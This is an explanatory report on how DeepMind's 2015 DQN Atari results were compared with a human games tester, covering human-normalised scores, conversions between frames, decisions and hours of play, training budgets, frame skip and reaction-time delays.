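# Human Play Time, Agent Frame Counts and Human-Normalised Scores in Atari Learning Benchmarks

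## How DQN and a human tester were compared on 49 Atari games in 2015

Researchers who build game-playing programs commonly report their results on Atari 2600 games as a percentage of a human player's score. This convention comes mainly from a comparison that Google DeepMind, an AI company in London, published in *Nature* in February 2015. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues described a program called the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. They compared its results with those of a professional games tester and concluded that DQN had reached "a level comparable to that of a professional human games tester". The comparison depended on many choices about who played, for how long and under what rules, and anyone who reuses the tester's scores also adopts those choices.

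### The console and the emulator

The Atari 2600 is a home video game console that went on sale in 1977 and stayed on the market for over a decade. It has a 1.19 MHz processor, 128 bytes of working memory and a picture 160 pixels wide and 210 high. The joystick has three positions on each axis and a single button, which gives a player 18 possible actions. More than 500 games came out for it, from shooters and sports games to puzzles.

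In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) made the console's games into a test for learning programs. Their software, the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), runs the original games in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. It sends the screen image to the playing program (the agent), accepts joystick actions in return, and reads the score and whether the game has ended. The games appealed partly because independent companies had designed them for people, so experimenters could not design them to favour a particular algorithm. The emulator is also fast, producing up to 6,000 screens a second, compared with 60 at normal speed.

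In the first human comparison on this platform, Bellemare and colleagues reported the average of five games by a beginner who had never used an Atari, and said they were not trying to set an accurate human benchmark. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) then tested an early version of DQN on seven games. On three of them, it outscored a human they described as an expert. The 2015 paper extended the test to 49 games and described in more detail how the human had played.

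A frame is one screen image, and at 60 frames a second an hour of play comes to 216,000 frames. A decision, which many papers call an agent step, is one choice of action by the agent. The frame skip is the number of frames for which the emulator repeats each chosen action. DQN's frame skip in 2015 was 4, so it made 15 decisions per second of play. Papers do not always make clear whether they are counting frames or decisions. *Go-Explore* (2019), a paper on Atari games in which rewards are hard to find, calls the emulator's images "game frames" and those on which the agent acts "training frames", and notes that there are usually four times as many game frames as training frames. An episode is one game from reset to game over, or to a time limit if that comes sooner.

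### Learning from the score

DQN uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In Atari games, the reward is the change in the score. Nobody tells the program which object on the screen it controls, what each joystick position does or what the goal of the game is.

The program's core is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Its input is the four most recent screens, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. For each action the game allows (4 to 18, depending on the game), the network estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Later rewards count for less, by a factor of 0.99 per decision,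 so a point 100 decisions away (under seven seconds of play) has about 37% of its full weight.

During training the program compares each estimate with a target:

target = reward just received + 0.99 × highest estimate for the next screen

Suppose a shot earns a reward of 1 and the best action on the next screen has an estimated value of 10. The target is then 10.9. If the network estimated the value of shooting at 8, the program adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap. Because the targets contain estimates, errors can compound and learning can fail. Mnih and colleagues addressed this in two ways. The program stores its most recent million frames of experience and learns from random samples of them, so that a run of nearly identical screens does not dominate. It also calculates the targets with an older copy of the network, which it replaces only at intervals. The agent starts by acting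 entirely at random to discover what works. The random share of its actions falls to 10% over the first million frames and stays there for the rest of training.

DQN is a learning procedure, which DeepMind used to train a new network from scratch for each game. The human tester was therefore compared with 49 specialised networks, which shared the same design and settings. Each trained for about 38 days of game time, according to the paper. The researchers chose the settings through an informal search on five of the 49 games. Because point values differ so much between games, the program counted every gain during training as +1 and every loss as −1. This meant that training ignored the size of each gain or loss, although the test results are in real points.

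### The human-normalised score

Raw scores do not compare across games. The tester averaged 9.3 points in Pong and 69,571.3 in Private Eye. Mnih and colleagues therefore put every result on a common scale, the human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play comes out at 0% and the tester's average at 100%. Space Invaders will do as an example, with raw scores from Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a DeepMind follow-up that spread DQN's training over many machines. Random play averaged 148.0 points, the tester 1,652.3 and DQN 1,975.5:

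100 × (1,975.5 − 148.0) / (1,652.3 − 148.0) = 100 × 1,827.5 / 1,504.3 = 121.5%

Subtracting the random score removes the points a player would get by pressing buttons at random. It also makes the scale usable in games with negative scores, such as Pong, where random play averages −20.7.

The zero point depends on how the random player behaves. DeepMind's random player picked a new action ten times a second, because a person can press the fire button about that fast. DeepMind also tried a random player that picked a new action on every frame. This changed DQN's normalised score by more than 5% in only six games, and DQN was far ahead of the human tester in all six, so the zero point is fairly reliable.

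### How each side played its test games

The two tests had the same time limit and the same emulator but differed in most other respects.

| | DQN | The 2015 tester |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | about 38 days of game time per game | about 2 hours of practice per game |
| Number of test games | 30 | around 20 |
| Longest test game | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Start of each game | after a random number of idle moves | no special start mentioned |
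| Choice of action | the network's, with 5% random actions | the tester's own |
| Pace | one decision every 4 frames | live play at 60 frames a second |
| Sound | off | off |
| Pausing, saving, reloading | no rule stated | forbidden |
| Reported result | average score | average score |

The idle moves and random actions are there because the emulator has no randomness. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that every game begins in the same state and that the same sequence of actions always leads to the same outcome. A program could in principle score well by memorising one long sequence of joystick moves, without looking at the screen. Starting each game with a random number of idle moves, known as a no-op start, prevents the simplest version of this.

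DQN also took 5% of its actions at random, or about 225 of the 4,500 decisions in a full five-minute game. This surely hurt the agent in some situations, but Machado and colleagues observe that agents on the ALE tend to score better with a little randomness than with none, so it would be wrong to raise DQN's scores to compensate. They also report that DeepMind tested the network at regular intervals during training and used the best version for the final test games. The human tester's figure involved no such selection and is a plain average of around 20 games.

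The human tester practised each of the 49 games for two hours, or 98 hours in total. Playing 20 test games of up to five minutes on each could have added about 82 more. Mnih and colleagues do not say how those hours were spread out, or whether the tester kept improving during the test games.

### What the paper claimed

DQN scored above 75% on the human-normalised scale in 29 of the 49 games. The paper used 75% as its working definition of "broadly comparable with or superior to" the tester, and the line in its results chart between "at human-level or above" and "below human-level" is at the same score. DQN also beat the best earlier learning programs in 43 of the games, a result that does not depend on the tester.

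The paper gives no reason for choosing 75% over another number as the threshold for human-level play. The convention is somewhat generous, since an agent can score clearly below the tester and still count as human-level. In Space Invaders, the threshold is about 1,276 points, while the tester scored 1,652. The claim about "a set of 49 games" is likewise based on the number of games in which DQN reached the threshold, which was 29. It fell short in the other 20, or about two in five.

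DeepMind's public account differed slightly from the paper. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) wrote that DQN performed at more than 75% of the level of "a professional human player" in more than half the games. The paper's term, "games tester", is safer to repeat because a tester's job is to find faults in games rather than to play for high scores.

### What the test equalised and what it left out

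Mnih and colleagues took care to match what the tester and DQN could see and hear. The tester used the same emulator as the agent, at the console's normal 60 frames a second, with the sound off so neither could hear the game. They describe DQN as "privy only to the inputs a human player would have". This is about right for the picture and the score, and if anything the tester had the better view, in full colour and at full resolution. During training, in games with a life counter, the emulator also sent DQN the number of lives left, and the program treated the loss of a life as the end of an episode. A person can usually see the number of lives on the screen.

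The paper refers to one professional tester but gives no age, no record of play and no indication of whether this person already knew any of the 49 games. It shows the spread of DQN's scores over 30 plays of each game but gives only an average for the tester. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the tester's average of 1,652 points in Space Invaders came from consistent scores or from a mixture of very good and very bad ones.

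Standards for this kind of reporting have since become more explicit. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology, reports should give the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any important differences between the human test and the AI test. The 2015 paper would do poorly on qualifications and recruitment but well on testing conditions, even by the usual practice of 2026. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports for models that answer questions about images. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for participants. DeepMind had reported the time limit, the practice time, the frame rate and the rule against pausing, and these details made much of the later criticism of its comparison possible.

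Better reporting might not be enough to make such a contest fair. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) looked at matches between people and programs, from backgammon to the online battle game Dota 2, and argued that no completely fair comparison exists because programs differ from people, and from each other, in too many ways at once. This is a persuasive objection to inferring "human-level intelligence" from a game score. But researchers can still examine the differences one at a time, and on Atari they can quantify most of them.

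Interpreting the comparison depends on how many hours of play a given number of frames or decisions represents, and on how long each side had to react to what appeared on the screen. It is unclear what a percentage means in a game like Video Pinball, where the tester scored barely more than random play, and another person might have set the 100% mark elsewhere. It is also unclear whether the five-minute limit and the few idle moves at the start favoured DQN or the tester. The difference in practice may be the hardest to account for, because the tester had a lifetime of seeing how objects move before the two hours of practice, while DQN started its 38 days of play with no experience.

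## Converting frames, decisions and training runs into hours of play

Anyone who compares DQN's training with the tester's two hours of practice needs to know how long DQN played. Mnih and colleagues wrote that they trained each network for "50 million frames", which they described as "around 38 days" of game experience. At 60 frames a second, those two figures do not match:

50,000,000 / 60 = 833,333 seconds = 231.5 hours = 9.6 days

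They match only if the 50 million are decisions, each lasting four frames:

50,000,000 × 4 / 60 = 3,333,333 seconds = 925.9 hours = 38.6 days

Later researchers have taken the 50 million to be decisions. *MinAtar* (2019), which introduced five simplified games modelled on Atari ones, gives DQN's budget as 50 million frames and notes that this means 200 million emulator frames. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) also gives the standard DQN run as 200 million frames, or 50 million agent steps.

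The program's design supports this reading. DQN stores one record each time it chooses an action, so the million "frames" in its memory are also decisions and cover 18.5 hours of play. On this reading, the share of its actions chosen at random falls to 10% over the first 18.5 hours of training, not the first 4.6.

All these figures are for one game. DeepMind trained 49 networks, and *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) puts their combined training at 9.8 billion frames, or about 5.2 years of play.

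### The tester's two hours in the same units

Two hours of practice at 60 frames a second is 432,000 frames. At DQN's rate of one decision every four frames, it is 108,000 decisions. The ratio between the two sides is therefore:

200,000,000 / 432,000 = 463

DQN had about 460 times as much practice on each game as the human tester. This ratio is approximate because Mnih and colleagues give the tester's practice time as "around 2 h". The ratio would be 617 if the tester practised for an hour and a half, and 370 if the tester practised for two and a half hours.

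The test games also add to the tester's playing time. About 20 games of up to five minutes add at most 100 minutes, or 360,000 frames. The tester could therefore have played for 3 hours and 40 minutes by the end, which would lower the ratio to 253. But this overstates the practice behind the tester's score, which is an average over all the test games, including the early ones. If every game lasted the full five minutes, the tester had played for about 2 hours and 50 minutes by the middle of the series, which gives a ratio of 327. Shorter games would bring the ratio closer to 463. On any of these counts, the ratio is several hundred to one.

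DQN's own test games do not change the ratio, because the network had stopped learning by then. It also played test runs during training. Mnih and colleagues plotted its progress on Space Invaders over 200 training epochs, and each point comes from a separate run of 520,000 frames. If they made one such run per epoch and counted emulator frames, these runs add 104 million frames, or 20 days of play. The 38 days rightly exclude these runs, because the network learned nothing from them.

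Counting decisions instead of hours still gives a ratio of 463 (50 million divided by 108,000), provided both sides are converted at the same rate. Mixing the units gives the wrong ratio. Dividing DQN's 50 million decisions by the tester's 432,000 frames gives 116, which is too low by a factor of four. Dividing DQN's 200 million frames by the tester's 108,000 decisions gives 1,852, which is too high by the same factor.

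Mnih and colleagues did not report how often the tester moved the joystick or pressed the button, so the tester's decisions can't be counted. If the tester made ten decisions a second, as DeepMind's random player did, two hours would contain 72,000 decisions and the ratio would be 694. Even a log of joystick movements would omit decisions to hold still. Measuring play in hours avoids this problem.

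The ratio also treats each game separately, although the tester could carry experience from one game to the next and the networks could not.

### Common training budgets

The 200-million-frame run was still in use in 2026, when *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* used it for the main experiments and 100 million frames for the secondary ones. Castro lists other budgets of 4, 40 and 100 million frames, and suspects that the cost of computing explains most of these choices. Atari 100k, a benchmark that Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced in 2020, is at the low end and allows the agent 100,000 decisions per game.

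The table converts the usual budgets at a frame skip of 4.

| Budget per game | Frames | Decisions | Game time | Multiple of the tester's practice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Atari 100k | 400,000 | 100,000 | 1.85 hours | 0.93 |
| The tester's practice | 432,000 | 108,000 | 2 hours | 1 |
| 10 million frames | 10 million | 2.5 million | 46.3 hours | 23 |
| Standard DQN run | 200 million | 50 million | 38.6 days | 463 |
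| 1 billion frames | 1 billion | 250 million | 193 days | 2,315 |
| Largest runs | 90 billion | 22.5 billion | 47.5 years | about 208,000 |

The last row comes from *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021), which collected the training budgets of published Atari agents. The largest budget grew from 200 million frames in 2015 to 90 billion about five years later, doubling roughly every seven months. At normal speed, a 90-billion-frame run would take almost as long as the time since the Atari 2600 went on sale in 1977. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) similarly converts a run of 100 billion frames to 52.7 years and points out that no human record holder can have practised for that long, because the games are not that old.

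*The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset* (2017) contains 2,367 recorded games that people played on five Atari titles, totalling about 9.7 million frames or 45 hours. That is less than 5% of the time DQN played on a single game.

Even specialists get the conversions wrong. Castro's introduction gives 200 million frames as "around 38 hours" when it should be days, and Dorner's article contains the same error. Castro's next sentence gives Atari 100k as just under two hours, so a reader would conclude that the small benchmark allows about a twentieth of the standard amount of play, when it allows a five-hundredth. The number 108,000 can also cause confusion because it is both the tester's practice measured in decisions and a common time limit for one test game measured in frames. As a time limit, it means 30 minutes.

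### Frame skips that multiply

The first ALE experiments measured training in episodes. Machado and colleagues point out that this favours agents that learn early, because in many games a better player survives longer and so gets more experience from the same number of episodes. Counting frames removes that advantage. They also recommend including skipped frames in the count, since the frame skip is part of the agent's design. Bellemare and colleagues originally used a skip of 5, at which 50 million decisions would take 48 days of play, compared with 38.6 days at a skip of 4.

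Counting decisions instead of frames is more informative for studying how much data the network learned from. At a frame skip of 4, the standard software gives the network one picture per decision, made by combining the last two of the four frames. DQN's network therefore received 50 million new pictures during training, and half of the 200 million frames never reached it in any form. The duration of play is a better basis for comparison with a person, who watches the game continuously.

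Whichever unit researchers choose, they need to know the real frame skip, which is easy to get wrong. The emulator can repeat each action, and so can the software between the emulator and the agent. If both do, the two skips multiply. This happened in the experiments for *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2026), a method that gives an agent extra reward for choosing actions that were common in its own best games. The paper discloses that the emulator and the software each had a skip of 4, so the agent held each action for 16 frames, or slightly more than a quarter of a second.

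Pham and colleagues trained their agent for 10 million decisions, a fivefold saving over the 50 million used for the earlier agents in the same results table. In frames, the budgets are 160 million and 200 million, so their agent used only 20% fewer. It had almost 31 days of play, whereas assuming the usual frame skip would give 7.7 days. They acknowledge that the table compares "fewer decisions under coarser control, not matched sample efficiency", but their abstract reports the fivefold figure.

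The same accident would do more damage on Atari 100k, where the budget is supposed to resemble two hours of human play. With two skips of 4, 100,000 decisions would last 7.4 hours. Researchers can avoid the problem by starting from a version of the emulator with no frame skip and adding a single skip of 4, as *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) does. A budget is easy to check when a paper states the number of decisions, the frame skip and the resulting number of frames, as *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) does.

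### Game time and wall-clock time

According to Nair and colleagues, training DQN on 38 days' worth of play in one game took 12 to 14 days on a single GPU, a processor that suits the calculations in neural networks. That is about three times normal playing speed. Dorner gives a shorter time of 9.5 days, or about four times normal speed. The emulator can run far faster than that, so most of the time went into the network's calculations.

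Gorila, Nair and colleagues' distributed version of DQN, shortened training time by running 100 copies of the game at once. Each copy had its own player, store of experience and learner, which calculated changes to the network's weights. The learners sent these changes to a central set of machines that held the shared weights, and the players regularly fetched the latest version. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that Gorila used 130 machines in total.

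Gorila trained for up to six days. In tests that began from positions in a human's game, it passed DQN's score on 19 of the 49 games within 6 hours, on 30 within 24 hours and on 38 within 36 hours. Nair and colleagues describe this as a roughly tenfold reduction in training time for most games. This shortens the wait for results but does not show that Gorila needed less practice, because its hundred players gathered experience about a hundred times as fast as one. If each had played only at normal speed, six days would have produced 600 days of play, more than 15 times what DQN had. Nair and colleagues suggest that seeing more of each game may be one reason Gorila handled unfamiliar positions better.

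Gorila trained for six days on 130 machines, or 780 machine-days, about 60 times DQN's 12 to 14. The machines were not all alike, so this is a rough measure of computation, but the difference is too large for that to change which system used more.

Later systems widened the gap between play time and wall-clock time much further. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (2018) introduced Ape-X, which used 360 players and one GPU and got through its first billion frames in five to six hours. Those frames amount to 193 days of play. The frame counts and durations for the three later agents below come from Dorner.

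| Agent | Frames per game | Game time | Wall-clock time | Hardware |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| DQN (2015) | 200 million | 38.6 days | 12 to 14 days | one GPU |
| Ape-X (2018) | 22.8 billion | 12 years | 5 days | one GPU and hundreds of processor cores |
| R2D2 (2018) | 37.5 billion | 19.8 years | 5 days | one GPU and hundreds of processor cores |
| MuZero (2019) | 20 billion | 10.6 years | 12 hours | tens of TPUs (Google's AI chips) |

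Ordinary DQN has also become faster to train. *Dopamine* (2018), a research software package, ran DQN on Pong at about 800 frames a second, so 200 million frames would take 2.9 days. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* then cut a full run from 25 hours to 9 on a single desktop graphics card, mainly by organising the work better.

These improvements make wall-clock time a bad measure of the practice gap. In 2015, DQN's training took roughly 150 times as long as the tester's two hours. With the 2021 software it took only 4.5 times as long, though it still required 926 hours of play.

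The word "faster" can refer to play time or computing time. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) uses it for play time. The "200x" is the reduction in frames relative to Agent57, a DeepMind agent that needed nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of play, to pass the human reference score on all 57 games of a larger benchmark. The figure does not measure how long the computers ran.

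### Learning from the same play several times

Frames also fail to show how hard a program works on its experience. DQN made one update to its network for every four decisions, and for each update it drew 32 records from its memory. The average number of times it used each record is:

32 / 4 = 8

Over a full run, this comes to 12.5 million updates, which use 50 million records a total of 400 million times, or eight times each on average. Played back at normal speed, with repeats included, the records would last 309 days. Because the draws are random, some records are used more often than others, but the chance that a record leaves the memory unused is only about 1 in 3,000. The paper's step-by-step algorithm shows an update after every decision, which would raise the average to 32 uses per record, but its list of settings gives the interval of four decisions that DeepMind used in the experiments.

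The sensible comparison is between hours of actual play. Multiplying the 463 by eight to say that DQN had 3,700 times as much practice would be a mistake, because going over old records shows the program no new situations. The tester may have done something similar, since people can think about a game after they stop playing, but nobody can count those repetitions. Mnih and colleagues cite evidence that the brain reactivates recent experiences during rest as a parallel to DQN's memory.

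Reuse matters more for judging how much computation an agent needs. Updating an agent's network more often can get more out of each hour of play but takes more computation. Two agents with the same number of frames may therefore have used very different amounts of computation, and a laboratory choosing between them would want to know the machine time as well as the game time.

Dorner compares how efficiently agents learn by counting the frames each one needs to reach a fixed score, so an agent that needs half as many frames is twice as sample-efficient. By this measure, the number of frames needed to match DQN's median score across 57 games halved about every 11 months between 2015 and the end of the 2010s. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* proposes dividing the normalised score by the number of frames instead. Dorner's measure is easier to interpret because half the frames always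 means half the play, while it is unclear whether twice the score means playing twice as well.

The efficiency matters most where nobody can speed up the game. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a program watches an Atari game through a camera and plays it by sending key presses to a separate computer. They note that a standard run at 60 frames a second would take more than 38 days, before adding computation time. They instead trained DQN for 10 million steps, and it reached about 49% of human-level performance. At four frames per step, those steps would take at least 7.7 days, because the game ran in real time, as it did for the tester.

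## Reaction time, frame skip and an emulator that waits

In the 2015 tests, only the human tester had to keep up with a running game. The Arcade Learning Environment sends the agent a screen, stops until the agent has chosen an action, and then produces the next frames. The tester played at 60 frames a second, and the game kept moving while the tester reacted. But the tester could move the joystick on any frame, while DQN could change its action only once every four frames. Researchers have since slowed the game down for people, delayed the agents, and varied how often agents decide.

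### One decision on each side

The emulator repeats each action DQN chooses for four frames, or 67 milliseconds (ms). No game time passes while the network calculates. If an object first appears in the last frame before a decision, DQN's response starts on the next frame, 17 ms later. If the object appears just after a decision, the response starts four frames (67 ms) later. The average delay is 2.5 frames, or about 42 ms.

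*Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) gives human reaction time in Atari games as 250 to 300 ms, or 15 to 18 frames. DQN makes about four decisions in that time. *At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018) also puts the average at about 250 ms and treats 200 ms, or 12 frames, as the shortest plausible human reaction. It notes that playing video games can improve reaction times. The professional tester in Mnih and colleagues' study may therefore have been quicker than average, but they give no figure. People also react somewhat faster to sounds than to images, but the tester played with the sound off.

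Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in play. The player needs to move left to catch the ball, but does so 287 ms (17 frames) too late and loses a life. Their example from Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, is about attention. The player was looking at one car when another hit the chicken 205 ms later, before the player could look at it and respond. DQN, by contrast, processes the whole picture at every decision.

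People anticipate events, so a reaction time of 250 ms does not make every human action 250 ms late. This helps explain how people can return a tennis serve. Firoiu and colleagues cite the flash-lag effect, an illusion in which people see a moving object ahead of its true position, as evidence that the brain constantly predicts the near future.

Recordings of human play also suggest that players anticipate events. *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (2020) trained programs to copy people's Atari play, and tested pairing each screen with the action the person took a little later. With recordings made at normal speed, the programs scored best on Q\*bert, Montezuma's Revenge and Space Invaders when this delay was five frames, or 83 ms. That is much shorter than the time people take to react to a surprise, probably because players had expected many of the events they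 were responding to. Slow reactions should therefore hurt a player most when something unexpected happens.

The emulator's pause probably mattered less to DQN than it might seem. Nair and colleagues report that DQN took 12 to 14 days to train for 50 million decisions, or about 22 ms per decision, including learning. Each action lasts 67 ms, so the network could have kept up with a live game. Most of its speed advantage over humans came from receiving the picture and operating the joystick instantly, while humans have to use their eyes and hands.

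### Deciding 15 times a second

A frame skip of 4 limits how precisely an agent can time its actions. DQN could not correct a move for 67 ms, while a person can let go of the joystick on any frame. But few people could make use of 60 chances a second. DQN could change its action 900 times a minute, whereas top professionals at StarCraft, a fast-paced strategy game, rarely exceed 400 actions a minute, according to Firoiu and colleagues. Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) adopted the same skip of 4 for OpenAI's Sonic the Hedgehog benchmark, and in *Gotta Learn Fast* they judged it more than enough to play Sonic well.

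Skipping frames also makes learning easier, because an agent that starts by acting at random explores further if it holds each action for longer. Suppose it pushes left or right at random for one second, or 60 frames. If it makes a new choice on every frame, the pushes mostly cancel out, and the typical net movement is √60, or about 8 frames' worth. If it makes a new choice every four frames, the typical net movement is 4 × √15, or about 15 frames' worth, which is twice as far.

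The other benefit of skipping frames is that later rewards count for more, because DQN discounts a reward by how many decisions away it is, not how many seconds. With a skip of 4, 100 decisions cover 6.7 seconds of play. They would cover 1.7 seconds if the agent decided on every frame, and 100 seconds if it decided once a second.

Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (*Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, 2015) tested how much frame skip matters on six games. They used neuroevolution, which improves a population of small neural networks by selection and variation, and gave the networks the positions of objects instead of raw pixels. They compared agents that skipped 0, 20, 60 or 180 frames between decisions. They counted only the frames in between, so their 0 is a frame skip of 1 in this report. They ran each setting five times for 200 generations, with 100 games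 per generation.

The best frame skip depended heavily on the game. Agents did best on Seaquest, a submarine shooter, when they skipped 180 frames, or made one decision every three seconds. The best skip was 60 frames for Space Invaders and Beam Rider, also shooters, and 20 for Q\*bert. Pong and Breakout needed the finest control, and Breakout agents that skipped 180 frames never scored a point. Braylan and colleagues suggest that long skips helped by broadening exploration and letting the networks link actions to more distant results.

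They scored each run by its best single game so far, which rewards a lucky game and makes the numbers hard to compare with DQN's averages. The comparison between skips is still sound because every setting was scored the same way. It suggests that a skip of 4 was a reasonable compromise for a program that had to use one setting on 49 games, and that it probably lowered DQN's scores in some of them. A skip of 4 also makes it harder for agents to rely on superhuman reflexes, which earlier researchers had seen in Bowling, Kung-Fu Master, Video Pinball and Beam Rider when agents acted on every frame.

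### Giving people more time

Zhang and colleagues recorded people playing under conditions closer to the agent's. Four amateurs who already knew the games played 20 Atari titles while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The game stopped at every frame until the player pressed a key. Holding a key down let the game run at 20 frames a second, a third of normal speed. In one Frostbite position, a player needed a single glance and 217 ms to choose a move. In a more complicated one, the player looked around the screen for 1,158 ms first, in which time the game would have advanced 69 frames at normal speed.

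The dataset contains 117.07 hours of play and 7,937,159 recorded actions. If each action covers one frame, the players averaged 18.8 frames a second, close to the maximum of 20. They must have held a key down most of the time, so the experiment mainly shows how people play when the game runs at a third of its normal speed.

Results from programs that learned by copying people fit this reading. On the Atari-HEAD recordings, *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning* found small improvements from a shift of two frames, compared with five for games at normal speed. Two frames last 100 ms at 20 frames a second, close to the 83 ms that five frames last at normal speed. The players may have reacted no faster, but less happened in the game before they responded.

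Eighteen of the 20 games also have a score from the 2015 tester, and the Atari-HEAD players had a higher average on all 18. Their average was at least twice the tester's score on 13. The table shows nine of the 18 games, including those with the largest and smallest gains.

| Game | 2015 tester, average | Atari-HEAD players, average | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Breakout | 31.8 | 439.7 | 13.8 |
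| Asterix | 8,503 | 110,133.3 | 13.0 |
| Road Runner | 7,845 | 78,655 | 10.0 |
| Frostbite | 4,335 | 31,731.5 | 7.3 |
| Seaquest | 20,182 | 52,774 | 2.6 |
| Space Invaders | 1,652 | 3,527 | 2.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 15,693 | 28,031 | 1.8 |
| Enduro | 309.6 | 336.4 | 1.1 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 31.1 | 1.1 |

These averages come from 15-minute sessions. Zhang and colleagues also had one person play each game until it ended or two hours had passed. In eight games, the player's score equalled or beat the world record listed by Twin Galaxies, a body that verifies video game records. In Seaquest, for example, the player scored 585,570 points, while the record was 294,940. These scores could not count as records because competitors have to play at full speed.

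The extra time may not explain the whole improvement, because the players also differed from the tester. They were familiar with the games, while the tester's known preparation was two hours on each. Zhang and colleagues do not say how much the four had played before, and did not have them play the same games at normal speed, which would have separated the effect of the slower game from the effect of experience.

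The 15-minute sessions do not seem to have given the Atari-HEAD players another advantage over the tester, who was limited to five minutes. The researchers checked the eye tracker over 471 sessions, which at 15 minutes each come to 117.75 hours. That is almost exactly the length of the dataset, so the 15 minutes must be real time, not game time. At 20 frames a second, each session contains at most 18,000 frames, or five minutes of game time.

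This also helps explain the small gain in Enduro, a racing game in which the player scores by overtaking cars. A player can pass only so many cars in five minutes of game time, while the person who played for up to two hours reached 4,886. In Freeway, the tester's 29.6 was already close to the record of 34, which left little to gain. Breakout is better evidence that time matters, because a player who reacts late loses the ball, though some of the fourteenfold improvement probably came from practice.

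### Giving agents a human delay

The reverse experiment is easier to control, because researchers can run the same learning program with and without a delay. Firoiu and colleagues did this on six Atari games by putting a queue between the agent and the emulator. Each new action joined the back of the queue, and the emulator carried out the one at the front. They trained IMPALA, a DeepMind learning system, for 200 million frames per game with a frame skip of 4 and delays of zero to five decisions. A delay of four decisions is 267 ms, which is within the range of human reaction times.

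Results for Ms. Pac-Man were mixed, but longer delays clearly lowered scores in the other five games. This happened even though the agents had trained with the delay from the start and received the list of waiting actions as part of their input, which in principle gave them all the information they needed to adapt.

The cost of a delay depends on how predictable the game is. Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021), in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, show this with a very simple game that has two states. At each step the game switches to the other state with probability p, which is at least one half, whatever the player does. One action earns a point in the first state, and a different action earns a point in the second. If every action takes effect m steps late, the best fixed rule for choosing actions earns this share of the maximum:

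share = (1 + (2p − 1)^m) / 2

With a delay of four steps, a player earns 100% when the game is fully predictable (p = 1), 96% when p is 0.99, 70% when p is 0.9, and 50%, the same as guessing, when p is 0.5. A small amount of randomness has little effect over one step, but the effect accumulates over several.

Experiments on real games show a similar pattern. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Anokin, Rishav and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary agent with one whose five-layer network took one decision step to calculate each layer. The second agent therefore responded to a screen five decisions old, a delay of 333 ms at four frames per decision.

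| Game | Average score without delay | Average score with 333 ms delay |
|---|---:|---:|
| Boxing | 21.4 | 2.8 |
| Breakout | 15.6 | 6.3 |
| Assault | 887 | 660 |
| Freeway | 22.18 | 22.18 |
| Bowling | 37.2 | 37.9 |
| Space Invaders | 386 | 412 |
| Battle Zone | 3,683 | 5,336 |

Anokin and colleagues call these results preliminary. Each average comes from three training runs, each lasting a million observations (about 18.5 hours of play), and most of the agents were still weak. The identical Freeway scores suggest that both agents had learned the same simple habit, perhaps holding the joystick forward regardless of traffic. The apparent gains in Space Invaders and Battle Zone may be chance. The losses in Boxing and Breakout are much larger, as one would expect in games that demand quick responses.

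Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, ran Atari games at 60 frames a second without pausing while the agent calculated its next action, a setup called real-time reinforcement learning. A large network then acts too rarely, because the joystick stays in neutral until the next action is ready. Each action is also a response to an old screen.

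Riemer and colleagues solved the first problem by running several copies of the network with staggered starting times, so that a new action was ready on every frame. Adding computers can make decisions more frequent, but each decision is still based on equally old information. In Boxing, where the opponent is unpredictable, it was very hard for agents to stay at human level with a delay. In Krull, a more predictable action game, they passed the human score even with a substantial delay.

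Boxing should therefore be among the games where DQN gained most from its fast reactions. Pong and Breakout should be affected too. The ball is predictable between bounces, but the paddle is small, so a slight prediction error means a miss. Delay should matter least in games where the player chooses when to act, such as Bowling, or where movements follow a fixed pattern. None of these experiments reran DQN on the 49 games with a delay, so nobody can use them to correct its published scores.

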